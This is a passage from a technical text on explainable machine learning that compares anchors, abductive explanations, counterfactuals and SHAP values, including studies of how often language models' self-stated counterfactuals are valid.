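Checking an existing anchor takes only one run of the solver, so Ignatiev and colleagues could check thousands of them. They used the three datasets from the 2018 anchor experiments (on income, loans and re-arrest), plus COMPAS, on reoffending by criminal defendants, and German credit data. For each dataset, they trained a model with 50 trees per class, each three questions deep, and found an anchor for every distinct input.

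An anchor counted as "optimistic" if the solver found a counterexample. If the solver found none, the anchor was "pessimistic" if it contained an unnecessary condition and "realistic" if it didn't. The last two columns of the table give the average number of conditions in the anchors and in the abductive explanations that the solver made from them by adding or removing conditions.

| Dataset | Anchors | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic | Conditions in anchor | Conditions after correction |
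|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lengths help explain why the datasets differ so much. In the loan data, one or two feature values were usually enough to determine the model's prediction, and the anchors included them. Determining the prediction for German credit took nine values on average, but the anchors contained only about two because that was enough to pass the precision test.

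LIME's explanations had counterexamples in 24.0% to 94.1% of cases, a lower share than for anchors on every dataset except loans. However, the user has to choose how many features LIME returns, and Ignatiev and colleagues set that number to the length of an abductive explanation. LIME's lists were therefore usually longer than the anchors, which makes counterexamples less likely.

The 99.7% figure is the share of anchors with at least one exception, not an error rate. An anchor that is wrong about one in a million of the inputs it covers counts the same as one that is wrong about half of them. If every combination of features has some chance of occurring, an anchor is optimistic whenever its precision is below 1. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of only 0.95, so we should expect many anchors to be optimistic.

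The results of the 2018 experiments are compatible with the solver's. Anchors for boosted trees were highly precise on average in 2018, but less so on the re-arrest data than on the loan data. The solver's results for different models in 2019 follow a similar pattern, with exceptions to nearly every re-arrest anchor and to very few loan anchors. The solver's work also shows that exceptions are widespread across anchors, while the precision figures suggest that each anchor has few of them among ordinary inputs.

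The solver can also repair an optimistic anchor. It starts from all of x's features again but tries to remove those outside the anchor first, which tends to preserve the anchor's conditions. The repair took less than half a second on average for four of the datasets and about eight seconds for German credit. Finding the shortest explanation for German credit took about a minute.

### Counterexamples that could never occur

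A solver accepts any combination of feature values unless a constraint forbids it. In the income data, it could reject an anchor because of an impossible counterexample, such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) repeated the check with impossible combinations excluded.

They learned which combinations to exclude from the training data. Their program treated each feature in turn as if it were the prediction, and looked for if-then rules with no exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". If φ(z) means that z obeys all these rules, the requirement for an abductive explanation becomes

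$$\forall z:\;\Big(z_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\Big) \rightarrow \Big[\varphi(z) \rightarrow f(z)=f(x)\Big]$$

An input that breaks a rule can no longer be a counterexample. Yu and colleagues tested this on 62 versions of 24 datasets with three types of model. Decision lists are chains of if-then rules, and binarized neural networks have weights and activations that take only two values. The table gives the average percentage of anchors without a counterexample.

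| Model | All combinations allowed | Impossible combinations excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0 | 73.9 |
| Boosted trees | 13.9 | 73.0 |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6 | 70.1 |

So most of the anchors that failed the original check did so only because of inputs that contradict patterns in the data. This considerably weakens the 2019 criticism, although more than a quarter of the anchors still had counterexamples.

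The figures in the last column depend on the learned rules, which may exclude realistic inputs. On average, a rule held for over 99% of new rows, but with nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, a real person could easily break at least one. The solver would then ignore her even if she were a counterexample. The rules may also exclude too little, because an input can obey them all and still be very unlikely. The share of anchors with realistic counterexamples could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

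Excluding combinations also makes abductive explanations shorter. For boosted trees on the income data, the average length of the shortest explanations fell from 5.0 features to 2.8, because an explanation that includes "husband" doesn't also need "married". But the shorter explanations can be more misleading about what the model relies on. We can adapt a three-feature example from Yu and colleagues to another lender, which approves anyone with at least two of a steady income, low debt and a guarantor. Every past applicant without a guarantor had both of the others. Given that pattern, "no guarantor" is enough to prove that an applicant will be approved, even though having a guarantor counts in an applicant's favour.

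Yu and colleagues partly address this by identifying which learned rules each explanation needs. Their program tries removing the rules one at a time and keeps any rule the proof fails without. A person can then inspect the remaining rules and reject the explanation if one looks like a coincidence.

### Does a rare exception matter?

An anchor can have a few counterexamples and still meet its definition, even if all of them could occur. A counterexample refutes the claim that an anchor has no exceptions, but not the claim that it is 95% precise under a stated distribution.

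In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that if an explanation for a refused loan also fits applicants whose loans were approved, it offers no insight into why the first loan was refused. They conclude that explanations without proofs shouldn't be used in high-risk settings.

"No insight" seems too strong. If the lender approves 96 of every 100 applicants with a steady income, a steady income is good evidence that an applicant will be approved. But the objection is stronger when the inputs may change. If high debt becomes more common, the precision of "steady income" falls, while "steady income and low debt" still has no exceptions. The objection is also stronger if someone deliberately chooses inputs to get around the rule, since a single exception may be all they need.

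The evidence that anchors achieve their stated precision is mostly good. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, tested anchors on 13 datasets, with 100 inputs in each of five rounds and a precision threshold of 0.95. They explained predictions from single decision trees, random forests and LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The average precision was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every dataset and type of model.

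For LightGBM, though, the anchors achieved this by being extremely specific. On Taiwanese credit data, the average anchor had 1.6 conditions and covered 61% of inputs for the random forest, but had 142 conditions and covered 1% of inputs for LightGBM. Coverage was also 1% for LightGBM on five other datasets. The sample had only 100 inputs, so 1% is a single input, probably the one being explained. A rule that covers only x always has a precision of 1, so the perfect scores in those cases show little more than point agreement.

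The same study included abductive explanations, computed with PyXAI, a solver-based library. The table compares them with anchors on some of the random forests.

| Dataset | Conditions in anchor | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | Conditions in abductive explanation | Abductive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 18.8 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 33.2 | 0.02 |
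| German credit | 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 72.0 | 0.01 |
| Taiwanese credit | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 42.6 | 0.04 |
| Voting records | 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 0.19 |

On the income data, removing the last 1% of exceptions took about 16 more conditions and cut coverage to a twelfth. The lengths are somewhat inflated because Takemura and Inoue turned off PyXAI's option for simplifying rules. Even so, few people would read an explanation with dozens of conditions, and it would apply to hardly anyone else.

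The proof had much smaller drawbacks for single decision trees. Their abductive explanations averaged one to five conditions and covered at least as many inputs as anchors did on 11 of the 13 datasets. Abductive explanations were also faster to compute than anchors for both single trees and random forests, because the anchor search has to run the model on many samples.

The abductive explanations' measured precision was 1.00 almost everywhere, but 0.99 for random forests on three datasets. A correct proof rules out exceptions only for the model encoded in the solver's constraints, so those constraints may not have matched the forests exactly.

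### Allowing a known share of exceptions

Probabilistic abductive explanations are a compromise between the two kinds of rule. They allow exceptions, as anchors do, but with a probability calculated from the model instead of estimated from a sample. A set of features qualifies if, with those features fixed at x's values, the probability of the same prediction exceeds a chosen threshold. Izza and colleagues call this threshold δ, which in the anchor search stands for the permitted chance of a sampling error.

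For example, suppose a lender considers ten yes-or-no features and approves anyone with at least three in their favour. An applicant has exactly three. Her abductive explanation must list all three, because she could be refused if any one were left out. If all combinations of the ten features are equally likely and we fix only two of her favourable features, she is refused only if the other eight are all unfavourable, which has a probability of 1 in 256. The table gives the probability of approval for each number of fixed features.

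| Favourable features fixed | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 0 | 94.5% |

With a threshold of 95%, one feature is enough, and this rule would also pass as an anchor under the same distribution. Unlike an anchor's estimated precision, the 98.0% is exact, so it can't be too high because of a lucky sample. The choice of distribution matters as much as it does for anchors, and treating all combinations as equally likely is rarely realistic.

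Freeing features one at a time is less reliable here than for ordinary abductive explanations. If the program starts with all ten of the applicant's features fixed and first frees a favourable one, the probability of approval drops to 50%, because the seven unfavourable features are still fixed. The program therefore fixes the favourable feature again. Once it has freed the seven unfavourable features, two of the favourable ones are no longer needed, so it has to test the favourable features a second time. Even when no single feature can be freed, freeing two together might still leave the probability above the threshold. Izza and colleagues found that this rarely mattered for the types of model they tested.

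Calculating the probability can be much harder than finding a proof. A solver can reject an abductive explanation after finding one counterexample, but a program that calculates the probability has to account for all of them. For a single decision tree, the program can add up the probabilities of the paths that lead to each prediction. Izza and colleagues give fast methods for trees and several other simple types of model, but they describe the problem as prohibitively hard for classifiers in general. Sampling, as in the anchor search, avoids the exact calculation but brings back the sampling error.

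### Why large networks are difficult to prove things about

Ordinary abductive explanations also become harder to compute as models grow. The solver needs the whole model written as constraints, and each ReLU in a neural network can be either off or on, so a network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these without checking them one by one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues found boosted trees far easier to handle than the neural networks in their earlier work, and recommended their method for small and medium-sized models.

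The networks that Yu and colleagues explained in 2022 were small; the largest had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 units. At that size, a proof took about a fifth of a second, compared with 11 seconds for an anchor. But the anchor search only has to run the model, so it also works for large language models such as Llama 3.

Another option is to reason exactly about a simpler model that imitates the large one. *ReasonX*, the 2026 tool that takes its rules from a decision tree, does this by writing the tree as linear constraints. A rule that follows one path through the tree has no exceptions in the tree's predictions, but it can have exceptions in the original model's predictions wherever the two models disagree. On the income data, the trees matched the original model's predictions for 92.1% to 94.8% of inputs, depending on the trees' depth.

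Despite these disagreements, the tree's rules had an average precision between 0.964 and 0.988 in the tool's own evaluation, and they covered 51% to 69% of inputs. Anchors covered 17% to 23%, and their average precision fell slightly short of the threshold, at 0.893 for a threshold of 0.90 and 0.930 for a threshold of 0.95. The comparison probably favours the trees, because *ReasonX* returned a rule for only 70% to 92% of the inputs and left out the uncertain ones.

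## Why does a valid counterfactual always agree with the model?

An anchor lists features that keep the prediction the same, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that alters it. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the intended output for the altered input. Once a run of the model has confirmed this, the counterfactual must agree with the model at both x and the altered input.

### How a search finds a counterfactual

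Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here y′ is the target output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving far from x, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights can also do this, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input.

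As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a feature's values and their median. Dividing by it means that a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to understand.

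The search can return a valid counterfactual that isn't the closest one. Suppose another lender's score is the larger of the applicant's savings and half her income, and it approves scores of 1 or more. We measure both features as increases over a refused applicant's current values, so her score is 0, and the distance is the sum of the two increases. She would be approved with 1 more unit of savings or 2 more units of income.

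If the search starts from an income of 3 with no extra savings, only income affects the score. With λ = 100 and a target of 1.01, just above the threshold, the program minimises

100(income/2 − 1.01)² + income

and the minimum is at an income of 2. The score there is exactly 1, so the counterfactual is valid, but it lies at distance 2 when the nearest decision boundary is at distance 1. The search can't reach the nearer solution in small steps, because a little extra savings adds to the distance without raising the score. Starting from savings of 3 instead would lead to savings of 1.005. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, which makes a poor result less likely but can't exclude it.

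### Why validity brings agreement

LIME's line can be wrong at x because it only approximates the model. A counterfactual search needs no approximation, since both the original output and the altered one come from the model itself. "With 2 more units of income, you would have been approved" describes the results of two runs of the model. By contrast, CLEAR's regressions only estimated how much a feature had to change.

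This agreement covers only two inputs. A model that approves an income of £45,000 will usually approve £46,000, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee it. Wachter and colleagues also define a counterfactual as holding every other variable constant. An applicant who reaches £45,000 by changing jobs may also reset her years of employment to zero, and the model might reject that combination. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, so that the altered input describes a situation that could occur.

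### Three claims of increasing strength

A reader may infer more from "you would have been approved with 2 more units of income" than it states, such as that no smaller change would have led to approval, or that the lender would still have refused every applicant who differed from her by less. The table shows whether each claim holds for the lender that considers income and savings.

| Counterfactual | This change leads to approval | No smaller change leads to approval | Every closer applicant is refused |
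|---|---|---|---|
| 2 more units of income | True | False | False |
| 1 more unit of savings | True | True | True |
| 1 more unit of savings, if the lender refers scores from 0.5 up to 1 to a loan officer | True | True | False |

The last two claims are equivalent when the model can only approve or refuse. They differ in the bottom row because the model there has a third output. With 0.6 units of savings, the applicant would not have been approved but would have avoided an outright refusal.

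Running the model at x′ proves that this change leads to approval, but not that every smaller change fails. A single approved input closer to x would refute that stronger claim, but proving it requires ruling out every closer input. If there are few possible inputs, a program can try them all. Otherwise, it could use a solver like those that prove abductive explanations to search for an input z that is closer to x than x′ and that the model approves. If no such z exists, no smaller change leads to approval. As with other proofs about large networks, this is difficult when the model is a large network.

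### Equally close counterfactuals can give different reasons

In the original loan example, the applicant with a steady income and low debt would be refused if she lost either feature. "You would have been refused with high debt" and "you would have been refused with an unsteady income" each change one feature, which is the smallest possible change, so all three claims hold for both statements. Yet they give different reasons for the approval. If the lender reports only the statement about debt, the report is true, but the applicant may conclude that her income didn't matter.

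The reason a person sees can also depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For one Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted a result well below average. They searched for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search raised the grade-point average to 5.3, above the usual maximum of 4, and barely changed the exam score. After they adjusted for how much each feature varies, the search instead raised the exam score to 33.4 and barely changed the grade-point average.

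Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this can't show race was irrelevant to those predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on.

The search can stop at different solutions, so it can supply several counterfactuals to choose from. An applicant who expects a pay rise but can't save may find the income counterfactual at distance 2 more useful than the smallest change.

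### When validity fails

The search can miss its target. Suppose it looks for savings in the example above with a target of exactly 1 instead of 1.01. It then minimises λ(savings − 1)² + savings, and the solution is

$$\text{savings} = 1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

This is 0.995 for λ = 100 and 0.99995 for λ = 10,000, and the lender refuses both. Close to the target, the penalty for missing it almost vanishes, while each unit of distance is penalized as much as before. A program therefore has to set its target slightly past the threshold or check its result. Altmeyer and colleagues show a case where five methods were used to try to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and the classifier didn't classify one of the results as a 5.

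Rounding a counterfactual after the search can make it invalid. The law-school data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Changing these to 0 afterwards would have changed the predictions too. Wachter and colleagues instead fixed race at 0 in one run and 1 in another, solved for the other features each time, and kept the result closer to the original. Rounding to make a counterfactual easier to read can also make it invalid. If a lender approves incomes from £45,300 and its letters round to the nearest thousand, the letter will give £45,000, an income at which the applicant would still be refused.

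A counterfactual can also go out of date. Suppose a lender correctly tells an applicant in January that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. By the time she earns that much, the lender has retrained its model on newer data and the threshold is £47,000. The statement is still true of the January model, but she would be refused if she relied on it now. No check in January could have caught this failure, although running the model on the final, rounded values catches the other two.

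### Counterfactuals that language models state about themselves

When a user asks a large language model what would have changed its answer, it usually produces a fluent reply in the form of a counterfactual, but nobody has run the model on the altered input. Researchers therefore have to measure how often these counterfactuals are valid. They ask the model for a prediction, ask it to edit the input so that its prediction would change, and then submit the edited input as a new question.

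*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example from school mathematics. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama correctly found that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed an initial weight from 2 pounds to 3. The revision failed because the correct answer to the new problem is 22 and the model's own answer was 26.

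The tests covered seven models and six datasets. With a plain request and no record of the earlier conversation during the final check, between 0% and 13% of the counterfactuals for mathematics problems were valid, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 99% for sentiment in film reviews. When the earlier conversation stayed visible, validity on the mathematics problems rose for every model, and for one from 0% to 86%. A fair test needs a fresh conversation, because the earlier one includes the target answer and the model may simply be repeating it.

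Even a high validity rate may mean little. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-stated counterfactuals are also the smallest changes that alter the model's decision. They built three prediction tasks, on income, house prices and heart disease, each with few enough possible inputs (1,600 to 1,936) to ask each model about all of them. They used the answers to find the closest real counterfactual for every input. The decisions had only two outcomes, so the test covered both of the stronger claims.

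When seven models only had to give a counterfactual, an average of 97% of their answers on the income task were valid. But across all the tasks, only 3% were the closest possible. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time, but when asked to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors allowed. Such an answer is almost certain to be valid, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the model's decision changes.

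When asked for the smallest possible change, the models failed in the opposite way. Most of their edits on the income task were too small to change the prediction, so average validity there fell to 36%. The share of exact answers across all tasks rose to only 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. It can't be only difficulty with measuring distance, since o3 picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials. They also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts from the house-price task. The texts were about the boundary of some external model and didn't mention what DeepSeek-R1 itself would predict. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. They suggest the cause may be that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

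Larger models do better at changing their own predictions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Validity ranged from 3% to 96.5% and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The largest model in each family averaged between 87% and 94%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that their smaller models tended to be valid more often, but in their own results for plain requests, the larger model of each pair did better in 12 of 18 comparisons.

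Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the words behind a prediction and then edit only those words. The edits were usually smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important. But they were valid more often than edits from a plain request in only 11 of 20 comparisons, so a counterfactual that looks more sensible to a person isn't reliably more accurate about the model.

Validity was also low on medical questions. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to alter exam questions so that a different answer would be correct, and only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. One valid attempt doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of heparin, while an invalid one changed a man to a woman, which didn't change the answer. The 25.3% isn't comparable with the other figures because an attempt also had to be medically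 plausible and limited in scope. Two of the six models, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B, judged plausibility, and no clinician checked their judgements. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 judgements, so it must have judged many of its own attempts.

With a language model, even running the altered input may not show whether a counterfactual is valid. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by giving one model 50 wordings of its income question. Of the counterfactuals that originally failed, 91.4% failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain most of the failures. But the predictions did vary in a narrow band around the decision boundary, where the smallest counterfactuals lie. For those, it makes more sense to report how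 often repeated runs give the intended output than to call the counterfactual valid or invalid.

All of these tests used models weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Researchers will still need to measure validity as long as the model writes the counterfactual as text, rather than a search finding it by running the model.

### Valid counterfactuals that look nothing alike

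Altmeyer and colleagues accept that every valid counterfactual agrees with the model, but argue that this isn't enough. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified each result as a 7 with high confidence. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like the 9 with scattered interference, and only the third resembled a 7. All three agree with the model, so agreement can't help us choose between them.

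The nearly unchanged 9 came from the objective of Wachter and colleagues. They had anticipated the problem, noting that finding the closest counterfactual is essentially the same task as finding an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Images changed this way seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. Wachter and colleagues caution that counterfactuals for images won't be reliable explanations until researchers can describe that range better.

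Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a faithful counterfactual should also be typical of what the model has learned about the target class. To find out what is typical, they generate examples from the classifier itself. Starting from a random input, they repeatedly apply

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla E(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

where y⁺ is the target class, ε is a step size and r is random noise. The energy, E, is the negative of the raw score that the model gives the target class, so each step tends to raise that score while the noise keeps the examples varied. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these generated examples. Implausibility is its average distance from real training examples of the target class. The two measures differ when the model has learned a distorted picture of the data.

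The paper's own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search. One is the counterfactual's energy, and the other discourages inputs about which the model is uncertain. ECCCo detects this uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to list every label that can't reasonably be ruled out. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. The paper compares both with the original objective and with REVISE, which uses a second model, trained on the data, to keep its counterfactuals realistic.

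The table gives the results for California housing data, and lower numbers are better. The standard networks learned only to classify, while the joint energy models also learned to generate realistic examples.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, standard networks | Implausibility, standard networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
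| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the standard networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this as the right result for a model that has learned an unrealistic representation of the data, and they argue that REVISE's realistic counterfactuals could make such a model look better than it is. For the joint energy models, faithfulness and plausibility largely coincided.

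The size of ECCCo's advantage is harder to judge. ECCCo searches for inputs with low energy, and counterfactuals score better on the measure when they are close to examples that also have low energy, so some of the advantage is built in. On the digit images the differences were tiny, such as 0.243 against 0.247 for the simplest network. ECCCo's counterfactuals also tend to be further from x, which makes them harder to act on. The measure requires the model's gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

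### Valid counterfactuals with no data behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that counterfactuals should be connected to the training data. Suppose a lender's model approves most incomes above £45,000, but also approves incomes between £31,000 and £31,400 because of a quirk in how it fitted the data. No past applicant in that range repaid a loan. For someone refused at £30,000, the closest valid counterfactual is an income of £31,000.

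They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the target class, without crossing a decision boundary. The pocket around £31,000 fails because any path out of it passes through incomes for which the model predicts refusal. To test this, they fill the space around x with random inputs, run the model on each, and link those in the target class that lie close together. A counterfactual is justified if a chain of these links connects it to a correctly classified training example from that class.

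They applied the test to small datasets, using random forests in all but one case. The second column of the table gives the share of inputs with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. For the remaining columns, they selected inputs where more than a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, and recorded how often three existing search methods returned a justified one. All figures are percentages.

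| Dataset | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41 | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37 | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63 | 86 | 84 | 100 |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| Re-arrest | 81 | 94 | 94 | 98 |

Unjustified counterfactuals were therefore common, but the search methods mostly avoided them, even for the inputs most at risk. On the re-arrest data, where 81% of inputs had one nearby, at most 6% of the selected counterfactuals were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues didn't test the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the closest counterfactual. It might do worse, since methods with other priorities showed signs of avoiding the pockets more often. Logistic regression can't produce such pockets, because a single straight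 boundary divides its two classes.

### What someone contesting a decision needs

The applicant who was refused at £30,000 might reply that she needs to know about the pocket. The lender would have approved her at £31,000 but would refuse someone who earns £40,000. That is hard to defend, and she can use the counterfactual to argue so. If the lender reported only justified counterfactuals, it would tell her to earn £45,000 and she would never learn of the fault.

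Wachter and colleagues' account of counterfactuals supports this reply. They compare a model to a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he weren't a Capricorn, she wouldn't trust him" correctly explains her belief, even if the belief is foolish. A counterfactual likewise describes what the model's output depends on, which may not match how the world works. Challenging a decision is one of three purposes they propose for counterfactuals, along with understanding it and learning how to get a better result next time.

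The reply is convincing when someone wants to challenge a decision, but less so for the other purposes. An applicant who wants advice shouldn't aim for an income of £31,000, because the pocket could disappear when the lender next retrains its model. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation with no basis in existing cases would be useless and possibly dangerous. The doctor wants to learn about the patient, and a quirk of the model doesn't help with that.

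Altmeyer and colleagues' standard does not perfectly fit either purpose. It would keep an unrealistic counterfactual that reflects what the model has learned, which helps someone auditing the model as a whole. But a person contesting one decision can also use a counterfactual that is not typical of the target class. If changing a few pixels in a scan reverses a diagnosis, the patient has good reason to ask for a second opinion, whether or not the altered scan resembles anything the model has learned.

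## Can contributions add up to the prediction and still mislead?

Once the base value is set, local accuracy is a single equation with the contributions as unknowns. For the approved loan applicant, the two contributions must add up to 3, which is true of 1.5 and 1.5, 3 and 0, or 10 and −7. With ten features, we could pick nine contributions at random and choose the tenth to make the total correct. Checking the sum therefore misses any error that leaves the total unchanged, although a wrong sum does prove that the explanation contains an error.

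SHAP's other properties, with symmetry added, narrow the choice to one set of contributions for each value function v, which gives the model's output when only some features are present. But readers can still misinterpret those contributions. Someone who sees "steady income: 1.5" may conclude that the applicant would lose 1.5 points without a steady income, when she would actually lose 2.

### What the sum forces SHAP to divide

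Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values generally fail to measure feature importance. They object that the mathematics brings in properties people may not want from an explanation, and that the game it solves doesn't match the questions people ask. They advise against using the values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

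Additivity itself may be unwanted. The original lender's model adds an extra point only when both features are favourable, but SHAP has to split that point and gives half to each feature. This is a reasonable convention, although the model has no rule that adds half a point for income alone.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a model scores 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise, and ignores whether the applicant owns a home. Half the background applicants have a steady income. Of these, 80% own a home, compared with 20% of the others. If v is the expected output given the features present, knowing only that someone owns a home raises v from 0.5 to 0.8. For a homeowner with a steady income, SHAP gives 0.35 to income and 0.15 to home ownership. If v is instead calculated by drawing absent features independently of those present, income gets 0.5 and home ownership gets 0.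 Both sets of contributions add up to the prediction of 1 when combined with the average output of 0.5, but a reader of the first could easily conclude that the model uses home ownership.

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) found the same effect in a global version of Shapley values, which measures how much each feature helps a model predict over all inputs. In their simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, but both received importance. They propose that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Home ownership would then get zero, because it adds no information once income is known.

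### A decisive feature with a contribution of zero

SHAP can also give zero to a feature that completely determines the output. Suppose a lender gives every applicant with a guarantor a score of 1, while the score for everyone else depends on debt.

| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Guarantor, low debt (x) | 1 |
| Guarantor, high debt | 1 |
| No guarantor, low debt | 2 |
| No guarantor, high debt | −2 |

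The explained applicant has a guarantor and low debt. Her guarantor alone fixes her score at 1, and her debt makes no difference.

With all four applicants equally weighted as the background, the base value is their average score, 0.5. The average is 1 for applicants with a guarantor and 1.5 for those with low debt. The two orderings give:

| Ordering | Guarantor | Low debt | Sum with base value |
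|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor first (0.5, then 1, then 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt first (0.5, then 1.5, then 1) | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The guarantor's contribution is zero because it raises the average score when it is added first and lowers it by the same amount when it is added second. Local accuracy holds exactly, but low debt gets all the credit even though this applicant would score 1 with high debt too.

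Explaining the score against each of the four background applicants separately shows that the guarantor matters in two comparisons, but in opposite directions, which the average hides. Against someone with neither feature, the guarantor contributes 1 and low debt contributes 2. Against someone with low debt but no guarantor, the guarantor contributes −1 and low debt contributes 0. Against the other two, both contributions are 0.

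Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example of the same form, with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in place of 2 and −2. The feature that fixes the output again gets zero and the other gets 0.25, on top of a base value of 0.75. In general, if the scores without a guarantor are a for low debt and b for high debt, the contributions are

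$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}}=\frac{4-3a-b}{8},\qquad \phi_{\text{debt}}=\frac{a-b}{8}$$

The guarantor's contribution is exactly zero only when 3a + b = 4, which would be a coincidence in a real model. But debt gets a larger contribution than the guarantor, ignoring signs, over a much wider range. If b stays at −2, this happens for every value of a between 1 and 4.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

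Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such cases make Shapley values unsuitable for ranking features. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For the applicant above, the guarantor is relevant and debt is irrelevant.

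Counterfactuals lead to the same classification. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. Removing the guarantor changes the applicant's score to 2. Raising her debt alone doesn't change the score, and it isn't in any minimal set of changes because removing the guarantor is enough.

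One of their examples is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It works like an alarm that sounds only when it is unmuted and exactly one of its three sensors is triggered. In the explained input, the alarm is unmuted and no sensor is triggered, so it is silent and the output is 0. Muting it would not change the output, but triggering any one sensor would set it off. The only abductive explanation is therefore that none of the three sensors is triggered.

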